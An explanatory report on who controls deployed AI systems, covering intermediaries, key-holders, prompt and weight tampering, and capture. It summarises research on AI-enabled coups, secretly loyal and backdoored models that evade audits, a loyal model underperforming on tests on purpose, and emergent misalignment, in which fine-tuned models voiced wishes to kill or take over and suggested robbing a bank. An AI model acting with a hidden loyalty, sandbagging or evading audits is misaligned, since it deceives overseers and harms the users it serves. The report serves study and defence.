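# Who holds control over deployed AI systems: intermediaries, key-holders and the risk of capture

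## Who can change an AI system after release

A deployed AI system consists of a trained model and the programs around it. The model is a very large file of learned numbers, called weights, which a developer (the company or laboratory that made it) produced by training on enormous amounts of text. The surrounding programs collect a user's question, add instructions to it, send it to a data centre, run the calculation and return an answer. Several companies may own these parts. Anyone who can modify the weights can change the model's behaviour. People without that access can still change what the user reads, with less effort, by altering the surrounding programs.

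Many developers publish their model's weights, its standing instructions, or a document of principles for its behavior. Each of these is a published specification, which outsiders can compare with the running system. Publishing a specification does not prevent later changes to the running system by anyone with modification rights, meaning the practical ability to change it, whether or not they are entitled to.

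Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, use an old security engineering term, integrity, to mean freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise a system's outputs or behaviour. They argue that integrity gets less attention than confidentiality (nobody steals the weights) or availability (the service stays up). Companies work to prevent outages because they lose revenue straight away, whereas a quiet change to the system's answers may cost them nothing.

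### One request, from the screen to the model and back

In a hypothetical example, a tenant asks a housing-advice app whether her landlord may raise the rent with three weeks' notice. The firm behind the app has no model of its own and buys answers through a router, a service that forwards requests to one of several models and passes the answers back. The router sends her question to a host, a company that runs a model on its own machines and sells access to it. The app maker, router and host are all intermediaries, meaning parties between a model's developer and its user that can read, alter, replace or withhold what passes through them.

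Before sending the tenant's question to the model, the app adds a system prompt, a block of standing instructions from whoever runs the service ("give advice on this country's tenancy law; do not recommend particular solicitors"). It may also attach her earlier messages and some paragraphs of housing law, and run everything through a filter that blocks certain topics. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, sort such additions by whether they supply information, change how the model processes a request, bring in personal details, suppress material or only alter presentation. Because the effects accumulate, a person looking at a strange answer often cannot tell which addition produced it.

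Editing the system prompt is probably the easiest way to change an AI system after release. The prompt is ordinary text, and a new version can apply to every user from the next request onward. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, says in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* that correcting even one false belief in a model takes a lot of time and technical work, whereas anyone running the service can put text in front of the user's question. He would expect the inserted text to affect unrelated answers, and a careful change to the weights to affect only answers on the subject. Whoever edits the prompt need not be the app's author. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) distinguishes the party that hosts a program from the integrator who sets it up and may control its system prompt, though in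 a simple system one firm does both jobs.

The code that connects the pieces, called a wrapper, builds the prompt, formats the reply, and adds citations, disclaimers and safety notices. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), developers commonly take this code from published examples, and it can affect the text users see even when the software that runs the model is entirely trustworthy. In the tenant's case, a few altered lines could delete "check this with an adviser before you pay" after the model has written it.

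The question now travels to the router with a key, a secret that lets its holder log in to a system, sign a release or decrypt weights. The router uses this key to identify which account to charge. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) explains that developers use routers to manage such keys, cut costs, switch between models and hide the differences between suppliers behind a single address. An app maker who cannot see those differences will have trouble noticing a switch. The stakes are higher when the customer is a coding agent (a program that lets a model edit files and run commands), because a router that rewrites the reply also changes what happens on the customer's machine.

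OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* shows how much choice even an ordinary, honest router exercises. For each request, the service compares hosts on measured price, speed and reliability, then picks one at random, giving more weight to those that do better on these measures. If the request fails, the router sends it to another host. Two people who ask the same question in the same minute may therefore get answers from different companies' machines. Customers can name the hosts they accept and switch off the fallbacks, but by default the router chooses. They can also submit a ranked list of models. According to OpenRouter's *Models & Routing*, the router moves down this list when a model's hosts are down, are overloaded or refuse to reply on content-moderation grounds, so another model may answer a request that was refused.

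The host holds the copy of the weights that users' requests run on. It can run that copy as the developer released it or quantize it, which means storing the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and money. OpenRouter lets customers filter hosts by precision, from 32 bits per number down to 4, with "unknown" as one of the values, and warns that quantized models may do worse on certain prompts. A host that goes further and serves a different or degraded model under the advertised name commits model substitution. The line between quantization and substitution is not sharp, since low precision is a product option when the host discloses it but starts to look like substitution when it does not.

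A company that keeps its model's weights to itself can add its own instructions to the app maker's. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority, from highest to lowest: fixed root rules, system messages, instructions from the "developer" (OpenAI's term for the app maker), the user's instructions, and defaults that context can override. Only OpenAI can supply system messages. App makers may not know that a system message exists or what it contains, and users such as the tenant may not know about either that message or the app maker's instructions.

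The model's answer returns through the same intermediaries that carried the user's request, so each has a second chance to alter the exchange. The model's input doesn't show what the user will finally see, and there may be no single party with a full record. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for AI agents, in which the operator controls the prompts, tools and surrounding software, while the vendor runs the model and logs each call against an account. More generally, according to Neumann and Singh, each party typically sees and controls only the components it manages.

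| Layer | Usual holder | What a change there does | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt and filters | App maker's staff with edit rights; the developer too, if the model is closed | Alters the instructions or the blocked topics for every user from the next request | Colleagues who read the change log; users only through odd answers |
| Wrapper code | App maker, often reusing outsiders' code | Rewrites the question on its way in or the answer on its way out | Anyone who reviews the code or compares the model's raw answer with the displayed one |
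| Choice of host and model | Router company | Sends the request elsewhere; the router can also read, rewrite or drop the text | Router's staff; an app maker who sends test questions |
| Weights in service | Host, or the developer of a closed model | Alters answers in every app that relies on that copy | Host's engineers; outsiders with a reference copy to compare against |
| Original weights and new releases | Developer | Carries over into every copy made afterwards | Developer's staff; outside auditors with access |
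| Keys and log-ins | Administrators, release engineers, executives | Gives whoever has the secret the powers of its rightful holder | Whoever reads the access logs, if the intruder cannot edit them |
| Accounts, chips and legal permission | Cloud companies, chip suppliers, owners, governments | Restricts the service or ends it | Nearly everyone, though the reason may stay private |

Withholding is the easiest action on this list to notice, and rewriting is the hardest. Formal rank is a poor guide to who can do the rewriting. Banerjee and Aarne point to executives, who often have authority to override security controls and can pass off unusual access as a business need. They also point to junior engineers, who work directly on the weights and training data and attract much less attention than a chief executive.

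### Closed and open-weight models

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access. Anyone may download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most open-weight models are not fully open source, because their developers withhold the training data and code.

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can decide who gets access, watch for abuse, withdraw a bad release and send a correction to all users at once. These safeguards all depend on that one developer, which could send a harmful change to all users just as quickly.

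A closed model may still run on another company's machines. Amazon Bedrock, for example, is a service through which AWS, Amazon's cloud business, rents out other companies' models. AWS's *Data protection* explains that AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that Bedrock's own staff own and operate. The developer cannot enter those accounts, so it has no access there to customers' prompts or the model's replies. However, AWS's *Data retention* describes a mode, compulsory for certain models, in which AWS may keep customers' data and share it with the developer. The edition for AWS's European cloud labels that mode "legacy" and describes another in which AWS's own reviewers read the material and the developer does not. The term "closed" therefore describes who may have the weights, but does not settle whose staff run the machines or who reads the prompts.

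Customers can alter a closed model too, within limits, by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes a market in which firms use their own data and expertise to fine-tune models on the developer's computers. Each firm gets a model with changed behaviour but never holds the model file.

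A developer can publish the weights of a closed model at any time, but, as Tse and colleagues stress, nobody can recall them once they are published. The developer can no longer see how people use the weights and cannot force anyone to accept a correction. Bad actors can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, and well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident when they fine-tune on ordinary data. Each host can alter its own copy of the model but no one else's.

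Running downloaded weights on one's own computer is an underrated protection. It removes the router and the host from the path, and the developer cannot later change that copy. But the largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and skill to run, as Tse and colleagues also note, so most people will use them through a host that can change the system. The public weights show these users what the host should be running. Neumann and Singh accept that open weights help auditors look inside a model, but add that the wrappers and other components around it can remain opaque.

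OpenAI is fairly frank about the limits of its published principles. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the specification as a description of the model, not of the entire product, which also includes memory, monitoring and policy enforcement. OpenAI usually writes the specification for behaviour up to three months ahead, and concedes that its production models do not yet fully match it. A gap between the document and an answer is therefore weak evidence of tampering. It might come from a training lag, a host's low-precision copy or an edited prompt, which can look much alike from the outside. OpenAI also promises never to use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose, but the promise covers only its own products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages companies that build on its models to follow the same principles but does not require them to.

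### Corruption, capture and unilateral change

People who worry about control over AI systems tend to treat several failures as one problem, though they need different remedies. The housing app can illustrate each failure.

Corruption happens when somebody bribes, coerces or hacks a holder of modification rights. Suppose a landlords' association pays an engineer at the host to fine-tune the model so that it tells tenants most rent rises are valid. The host itself doesn't want this, so when a manager finds out, she dismisses the engineer and restores the original model.

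Capture happens when a party gains lasting control of a system and uses it for purposes other than the published ones. Suppose a property company buys the firm behind the app. It keeps the name and the published principles but tells staff to rewrite the system prompt so that answers steer tenants away from the rent tribunal. Every edit goes through the normal approval process, and nobody left at the firm has the authority to reverse it.

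A unilateral change is one that a single person or body can make without anyone else's consent. For example, an engineer at the app maker notices late on a Friday that the app has misstated a legal deadline, so she edits the live prompt to make the app refuse every question about rent. Although she acted in good faith, tenants whose notices expire on Monday get no help.

These problems can make one another worse. A bribe achieves most where one person can act alone, and corruption that nobody reverses becomes capture. But they need different remedies. A rule that two people must approve each edit would have stopped the Friday change and might have made the bribe more expensive, but it would not constrain the property company, which appoints both approvers. Most technical protections have the same limit, because they constrain the people who hold the keys, and the new owner can replace those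 people. Such protections include digital signatures on releases, attestation (a signed statement from a chip about which software it is running) and threshold schemes (any *k* of *n* key-holders must agree before an action takes effect). The power to act alone is also sometimes useful. If an app starts giving dangerous advice at midnight, its users are better off if somebody can switch it off without waiting for others to agree. Requiring more people to consent slows action down, and the right balance is probably different for switching a system off than for rewriting what it tells people.

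Any of these changes can be authorised or unauthorised, and announced or concealed. A change is authorised if the person making it is entitled to do so under the organisation's rules, a contract or the law. It is announced if the people it affects can find out about it. A new model version with release notes is both authorised and announced, while the bribed engineer's change is neither. The property company's rewrite is authorised but concealed, as is a host's decision to lower precision overnight under a contract that permits it. An intruder who publicises his change has made one that is announced but unauthorised. A change can also be concealed in the model itself as a secret loyalty, which *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines roughly as an undisclosed tendency to advance one particular actor's interests.

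Under Banerjee and Aarne's definition, a system's integrity fails when someone changes it secretly or without authorisation. An owner who openly rewrites the published principles and then alters the system to match therefore does not violate its integrity. Whether this counts as capture depends on whether the owner is held to the original published ends or the new ones. A tenant who relied on the original ends may well consider it capture, but no security check will flag the change.

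Several kinds of evidence bear on who changes deployed systems and how often. Theory can show how a party might gain control, but gives little indication of how likely that is. In controlled experiments, researchers alter a model themselves, so they know the right answer when they test whether anyone can detect the change, but a real intruder might act differently. Measurements of live services are closer to the tenant's situation, though investigators mostly see only answers and have to infer the cause. Incident reports and court records provide names, dates and motives for the cases that came to light, but the company at fault has often written the account. Rules establish who may change a system, which can differ from who is able to. Tests of technical safeguards show whether a mechanism works, but seldom whether any service has adopted it. Selection bias affects the incident record most.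 Banerjee, in an essay on sabotage, observes that the most successful operations are the ones nobody hears about, since victims are reluctant to publicise them and attackers have no reason to. Any count of known cases is therefore a minimum, and the true figure could be much higher for the less visible layers, the router and the weights.

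## Theories of how control is captured

The property company that bought the housing app still needed one employee to type the new system prompt and another to approve it, and either could have refused, resigned or called a newspaper. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar ask what happens once software can do such people's work. The report is about the seizure of whole countries, but the same mechanism would work in a firm of twelve people.

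### When nobody is left to refuse

The report does not number its premises, but the argument is easier to check with numbers:

1. Leaders depend on other people. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and their reluctance to follow illegal or cruel orders limits what he can do.
2. AI systems will surpass the best human experts at things that help in taking power, such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and will do physical work by controlling robots.
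3. Armies, governments and AI companies will replace many of their staff with these systems.
4. A few people will be able to decide whom the systems obey, or to keep the strongest systems for themselves.
5. Some of those people will use this position to take more power.

Conclusion: one person or a small group could seize a state, even an established democracy.

The claim that leaders depend on others has the best support. In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety, Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana whose leaders eventually handed power back because so much of society was unhappy with their rule. He also draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains military coups as contests over expectations. Soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so plotters capture a radio station and announce that they have already won. A minority can succeed this way if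 the majority does nothing. Davidson thinks one person might be able to seize power with the secret obedience of a tenth of a country's military AI systems, if the rest defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis.

The claim about capabilities matters more and is much harder to assess. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could run millions or even billions of copies of a human-level system, assuming each copy needs no more computation than a human brain. Whoever commands those copies would not need to persuade senior military officers to support them.

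Control over these systems could take three forms, which Forethought calls risk factors. The first is open loyalty to an institution's leader. A president could argue that military robots should obey the commander-in-chief, and during a war scare few people would delay deployment to settle how a robot should respond to an illegal order. The second is secret loyalty, most probably to an executive at the company that built the system. The third is exclusive access. Rising costs, AI that speeds up AI research, and government centralisation could reduce the number of leading projects. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had topped the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. Within each project, access could narrow further as AI systems replace researchers and as managers restrict dangerous capabilities to a handful of people.

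Obedient AI staff, hidden loyalties and concealed capabilities are more dangerous together than separately. A chief executive who has replaced his researchers with obedient AI systems can order them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation. Each generation can pass that loyalty on to the next, until an army buys a system that has it. A secretly loyal system could also do badly on purpose in tests, so that outsiders underestimate its owner's AI capabilities.

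Forethought's report states that all of these risk factors need AI far more capable than any available when it was published. Open and secret loyalties also need institutions to deploy the systems widely and give them real authority. Exclusive access does not require this, because a group with a large enough lead could design its own weapons or break into other people's. The premises about leaders' dependence on others and their desire for power need no new technology. A small-scale version of the argument needs only a coding agent that can edit a prompt and deploy it, which is enough to replace one reluctant engineer at the housing app.

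Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, objects that a company that trains an AI to hide a loyalty has learned that its AI can hide loyalties, so it should worry that the system is concealing a goal of its own. Even a 5% chance of that might deter an executive who already has a comfortable life. Davidson replies that an AI that can deceive does not necessarily want to deceive the company, and that the company might have private tests the AI has never learned to pass. Besides, a company that was going to deploy the system anyway has already accepted most of the risk. He concedes that a plotter would want to spread the system faster than a cautious company would, so fear of losing control to the AI would hold some plotters back.

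Davidson also raises technical doubts about whether a company could keep its control hidden. Someone could test a stored copy of the weights five years later with a better method and expose the plot. Armies use hundreds of different systems, and a company's general-purpose model would have to design hidden control into all of them while suspicious contractors checked the work. These difficulties apply mainly to companies, because a president could demand loyal machines openly, on the ground that he commands the armed forces.

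Forethought's main remedy is to have the published specification require AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone evade security or insert a secret loyalty. It also wants armies to buy from several independent suppliers. Filan points out that law-abiding AI systems could make a country too stable, since the United States began with an illegal secession. Davidson largely accepts this. He suggests that in a constitutional crisis an AI might predict how reasonable judges acting in good faith would rule, but someone would still have to decide during training what "reasonable" means.

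### Secret loyalties

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, focuses on hidden loyalties. It defines the principal as the actor the model serves, and a loyalty as secret if nobody has disclosed it to operators, auditors or users. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which summarises the paper, adds that someone must have caused the loyalty intentionally.

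The extra condition matters because a model might become loyal to someone by accident. Its training text contains many people and fictional characters who are loyal to their makers, and "help the boss" is a simple goal to learn. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests that something of this kind may explain why the chatbot Grok looked up Elon Musk's views before answering. If accidental loyalties are common, an executive caught deliberately training a model to be loyal to them can claim the loyalty arose by accident.

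A secret loyalty differs from an openly documented one only in disclosure. If the housing app has a published rule to list its owner's flats first, that is still a loyalty, but a tenant who dislikes it can use another app. The ICML paper says governance, market pressure and public scrutiny can "possibly" deal with such open loyalties, whereas secret ones need technical solutions. This is reasonable for companies with competitors, but less reassuring for Davidson's president, whose robots would be openly loyal.

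Someone who installs an ordinary backdoor chooses both a trigger and a response, for instance "when the year 2026 appears, write insecure code". Joe Kwon argues in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* that someone who installs a full loyalty supplies only a goal, "advance X's interests". The model has to identify X and X's interests, recognize opportunities, judge the risk of discovery, and choose what to do. Kwon expects this to defeat a standard family of detection methods. Those methods look for the shortcut a backdoor creates, a suspiciously small change to the input that flips the model's output, and a model that acts on its own judgment may have no such shortcut.

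Some secret loyalties are less sophisticated. The ICML paper classifies secret loyalties on two axes. Activation breadth ranges from a narrow trigger that the attacker chooses to the model continuously assessing every context. Action breadth ranges from one fixed action to any action the model selects to help the principal. The table uses a hypothetical property company, Harrow Estates, as the principal.

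| | Fixed action | Action chosen by the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow activation** | When a tenant names Harrow's largest building, the model always says the rent rise is valid. | When a Harrow director enters a password, the model helps him in any way it can, including by searching tenants' messages for weaknesses. |
| **Broad activation** | Whenever the model judges that a tenant might take Harrow to the tribunal, however she puts it, it leaves out the filing deadline. | In all its work, from tenancy advice to drafting council policy, the model looks for chances to help Harrow and picks the least conspicuous. |

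The top-left corner is hardly distinguishable from a backdoor, while Forethought's coup scenarios depend on the bottom-right. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker in this way, but think models may acquire them soon. Narrow loyalties are already possible. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes one, installed by fine-tuning, that favours a particular politician.

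To address this gap, the ICML paper proposes building models with known loyalties across all four corners and measuring how well existing defences catch them. It also calls for research on which ways of installing a loyalty are practical, how to protect monitoring systems, and how to remove a loyalty after finding it. Publishing this work could also teach attackers. The construction methods are more useful to them than the test results, so it would make sense to publish the results and withhold the methods.

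### Why integrity is a separate goal

The simplest reason to treat integrity as a goal separate from confidentiality is that a model can have one without the other. A company could keep its weights confidential and still ship a model with a secret loyalty, because someone may have tampered with the training data. The weights of an open-weight model are public, but a user can still check that her copy matches the released file. In *AI Integrity*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne complain that nobody has set out the threats to integrity and the defences against them, as the research organisation RAND did for confidentiality in *Securing AI Model Weights*.

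Attacks on integrity can be divided into sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Sabotage shows up in performance tests. A steady political slant is also fairly easy to find, because an evaluator can keep asking political questions, although people will disagree about what counts as neutral. Backdoors and loyalties are harder to find because they can remain inactive during testing.

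Subverting one widely used AI model can achieve as much as thousands of separate intrusions, with far less effort. *AI Integrity* opens with an invented scenario in which Chinese intelligence has spent years planting flaws in thousands of separate pieces of software. Each flaw took its own effort, and defenders soon repaired many of them. By 2028 a handful of coding agents write nearly all new American code, so Chinese intelligence corrupts the training data of one of them, and that agent plants the flaws. When the agent's developer discovers this nine months later, nobody can tell the good code from the bad.

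Integrity failures can happen without an attacker. *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* cites a 2023 case in which a corrupted database file forced the US Federal Aviation Administration to halt all departing flights. People noticed that failure at once because it stopped the service, but they might take far longer to notice a corrupted model that still gives fluent answers.

Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned training data the main route of attack. They give lower priority to direct edits of the weights, because a developer can easily spot crude damage by comparing the file with its saved checkpoints. They also worry about model swaps, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and replaces the real one with it. They recommend checksums (short fingerprints of a file that change if the file does) at each stage.

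This ranking suits a developer guarding its own training run better than it suits the companies further along the path. A host may have no training records to compare against, and it can swap a model without poisoning anything. The report also leaves financially motivated criminals off its main threats, on the grounds that stealing weights or holding data to ransom pays better for less effort. That is plausible for an attack on a frontier model, but it would cost a landlords' association very little to bribe one engineer at a host, and a host that substitutes a cheaper model saves money on every request.

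### Whether defenders have the advantage

A secret loyalty deliberately trained into an AI should in several respects be easier to deal with than hidden goals that arise by accident during training. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* observes that an attacker has to tamper with training through logins, data files and code changes, which defenders can restrict and log. The threat of losing his career or his freedom may also deter him. And he succeeds only if the AI acquires exactly the loyalty he intended, so he has to solve the difficult problem of giving an AI a precise goal.

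The loyalty must also be to somebody, so an auditor can work through governments, executives and employees with access, which is easier than looking for "any hidden goal" with no idea where to begin. A loyal model may need a way to recognise its principal, such as a password or private knowledge, and defenders can impersonate the principal and watch what happens. Separate companies can also have their models check one another. Davidson argues in the AXRP interview that a loyalty in one company's model gives little reason to expect the same loyalty in a rival's, so one company's system could control a military robot while another's could shut it down.

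Each of these advantages has a limit. An attacker, unlike a training accident, can study the auditor's methods and keep adjusting the model until it passes. Kwon, who also points out that the list of suspects is finite, warns that each one takes a lot of work to test, because an auditor has to separate real favouritism from noise across many situations. Cross-checking needs rivals of similar ability, and Forethought fears that one project will pull so far ahead that only its own staff can examine its models. Deterrence works poorly on people who expect to end up above the law. The difficulty of the task may not discourage attackers much either. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* guesses that many would accept a 90% risk of the AI taking over in return for a 10% chance of a loyal superintelligence.

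The defender's advantage depends on the company being honest and the attacker not being in charge of it. This is its most serious limit, because access controls and logs do little against an executive with the authority to override them. Forethought proposes security that also holds against senior executives, and giving outside auditors access to the training data and code as well as the finished model.

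A crude loyalty might also be of little use to its owner. Kwon notes that the model someone compromises today probably won't be in use when the stakes are highest, so a loyalty meant to help someone seize a country has to survive into later models. The compromised model must therefore interfere with the training data, weights or instructions that shape its successor, and defenders can concentrate their monitoring on those few places. A would-be dictator might do better to wait until AI systems can install the loyalty for him.

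This is a good argument against expecting a coup from present models, but crude loyalties still matter because most people who might want a model to be loyal to them are not trying to take over a country. Harrow Estates would profit within a month from the fixed action in the top-left corner of the table, and would lose little if the next version of the model dropped it. Crude loyalties also work for someone who needs only a few users to act. The politician's model in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* behaved normally for most people. It encouraged extreme acts, such as sabotage, only in users who already held extreme views and would help him by acting on them.

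### The dispute over open weights

Publishing a model's weights seems the obvious remedy if the danger is that one party controls the model. The developer no longer controls everyone's copy, and a user who distrusts one host can move to another. Publication also makes access less exclusive. Forethought wants developers to share general reasoning and strategic abilities with the public where they can, since people with similar tools can keep one another in check.

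Opponents reply that publishing a model's weights can't be reversed and lets every host, and anyone else with enough computing power, modify the model. The ICML paper reports that people can already give open-weight models secret loyalties that tests of the models' answers fail to catch. Publication also doesn't remove a loyalty that the developer trained in before release, so every copy has it.

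Suppose, for illustration, that in any year there is a 1% chance that somebody corrupts a given company's running copy of a model. If one developer serves everyone, there is a 1% chance that all users get the altered version. If instead twenty hosts each serve a twentieth of the users, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one host is running an altered copy rises to 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, though a single failure reaches only 5% of users. The expected share of users affected is 1% in both cases, but with twenty hosts small failures are much more common and a total failure is almost impossible.

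The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If small hosts are less secure than a large developer and each has a 3% chance of failing in a given year, the expected share of users affected triples. An attacker who needs only a tenth of the users needs only two hosts, and at 1% each, the chance that at least two fail in the same year is about 1.7%, higher than the single developer's 1%. That figure overstates the risk, because both hosts would have to be working for the same person. Hosts may also not fail independently. Those that start from the same poisoned release fail together, as do apps that copy the same wrapper code or rely on the same router.

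Apart from the risk of capture, open release may be dangerous because of what the model can do. Davidson says in the AXRP interview that preventing open release past a certain point might become necessary to keep terrorists from making biological weapons, but that it might never be necessary. This depends on how far closed models are ahead and how quickly defences arrive. Where public release is too risky, Forethought suggests sharing access among many people in the company, its auditors, the government and the legislature. This prevents exclusive access without letting anyone download the weights, but the company still controls the running copy.

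*Training AI to be Loyal* (Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath, 2025) proposes a model that a community builds, owns and controls, and that nobody may use without the community's approval. The model would be openly loyal to that community. This would avoid both a single owner and unrestricted copying, but it would require trust in whoever speaks for the community.

Publishing weights seems to protect well against one party capturing everything, but poorly against petty corruption. Its value depends on having many hosts and on users being able to tell when a host has changed the model. It also equalises power less than its supporters sometimes suggest, because a government or company with a million chips can do far more with the same weights than someone with a laptop.

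These theories identify routes to capture and the conditions each route needs, but not how often anyone takes an open route. People can check many of the conditions, such as whether one person can command a whole class of military systems, whether any rival can audit the leading company, and whether an engineer can replace a running model without leaving a record. Asked for the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, Davidson said 10% and called the figure "very made up". He reached it by supposing that two doubtful steps each had a chance of around 40%, which would give 16%, and then wondered whether he should go higher by adding the company route to the presidential one. History provides little basis for correcting his estimate, because people, not AI systems, carried out the more than 200 coups that succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer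 that has used its own weapons to overthrow its customer.

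## Experiments on changing a model and noticing the change

Every route to capture in these theories depends on two conditions: somebody can change a model's behaviour enough to be useful, and the people affected will not find out in time. Researchers can test both conditions by changing a model themselves, then measuring how far the effects spread and who notices.

### What one sentence in a system prompt can do

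Suppose the housing app's maker adds a line to the system prompt telling the model what sort of person it is talking to, such as a student or a pensioner. Many firms already tailor their services this way. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) measured how such a line affects six commercial models from 2024, a larger and a smaller one from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

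The test used 50 user identities, such as "Christian", "socialist" and "union leader". In one version, the system prompt told the model that the user was, for example, a socialist and that it should answer in a way that stayed true to that identity. In another, the system prompt contained only the standard line about being a helpful assistant, and the user's message began by stating the identity. The model then wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups, and a separate program scored how negative each description was.

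For each group, the researchers subtracted the least negative score from the most negative one. If a model's portrait of centrists had a highest score of 0.7, for a socialist reader, and a lowest of 0.2, for a centrist, the spread would be 0.5. They averaged the spreads over all 50 groups and compared the two versions of the test. When the identity came from the system prompt, the average spread was larger by 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.197 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.127 for GPT-4o. The difference was smaller for each company's cheaper model, and almost zero for GPT-4o mini (−0.003).

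When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as people who keep inequality and exploitation in place. For a user identified as a nationalist, it said that centrists lack courage. When the users introduced themselves instead, both got much the same bland paragraph about people who borrow ideas from left and right.

The models also ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 invented scenarios. The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which, for rankings without ties, is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It equals 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. In an organ-transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered A, C, B, D when the system prompt said that the user was Black, and A, B, C, D when the user said so. Of the six pairs, only B and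 C changed order, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The first answer was also written in imitation of Black American speech. Five of the six models moved further from their ordinary rankings when the system prompt stated the identity than when the user did. In the larger models, however, hints about the user's tastes and habits had more effect in the user's own message than in the system prompt.

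Only the system prompt told the model to stay true to the identity, so some of the gap may come from that extra instruction and not from where the identity was placed. This matters to a scientist who wants to isolate the effect of position, but much less to a tenant, because the app maker chooses both the words and where they go. A firm that only wanted its model to sound friendlier could unintentionally change which tenants' cases the model treats as urgent.

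### Side effects of changing the weights

Guzdial, the researcher who compared prompt edits with weight edits for 404 Media, expected a careful change to the weights to affect only answers on its own subject. A careless change can also affect answers on unrelated subjects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming answers that contained security flaws. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) describes how the model then expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world in response to questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

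Training on bad advice about everyday subjects has the same effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on these sets and tested them with 44 prompts designed to bring out malicious behaviour. The wrong answers produced broad misalignment in every subject, and the correct ones did not. When a user needed money quickly, one copy trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and a supervisor who skims the training data is less likely to spot them.

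The leading explanation is that the model learns a character, not just wrong facts. Web text includes many villains and swindlers, and it may be easier for a model to learn to "be the sort of person who gives bad advice" than to learn thousands of separate mistakes. Wang and colleagues looked for such characters with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features people can try to interpret. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned copy they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it suppressed the malice in the misaligned copies.

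Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did much the same with four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Adjusting single features made healthy models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and returned damaged models almost to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. The adjustments show that the features affect the models' answers, but calling them "personas" is the researchers' interpretation. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) suspect that personas describe a correlation more than a mechanism.

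The effect is also less general than the first reports suggested. Betley and colleagues found a 20% rate of misaligned answers on eight questions they picked afterwards for their interesting results, but a 6% rate on 48 questions they had chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore wrote a larger test of 240 unfinished sentences for a model to complete, such as one about what it would do to somebody who betrayed its trust. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and counted only the difference between the two, because almost any fine-tuning weakens some good behaviour.

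GPT-4o again became misaligned. But of 12 open-weight models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion) did so in both training runs. Three others did so in one of the two. Larger models tended to become more misaligned (a correlation of 0.67 across 13 models), though that figure depends mostly on the very largest models, and GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate.

Most of the affected models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. Stopping training at the last saved copy that showed no significant misalignment preserved 93% of that skill on average. An honest firm can do the same by saving copies as it fine-tunes and testing them on subjects other than the one it is teaching. Stopping early worked less well for reckless medical advice, which made all 12 models misaligned early in training. Some of that result is due to the test itself, because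 many of its unfinished sentences concern harm and safety, as the medical advice did. False advice to tenants is probably closer to the medical case than to the code, because the model learns to harm the person it is talking to.

Side effects like these might expose the bribed engineer at the host. If he trains the model to call invalid rent rises valid, a tenant who asks about something else might get a shocking reply. But this isn't a reliable way to catch him. Zhang and colleagues found that the damage varies widely between questions, with harmlessness scores from 73 to 99, so an investigator who asks the wrong questions could see nothing unusual.

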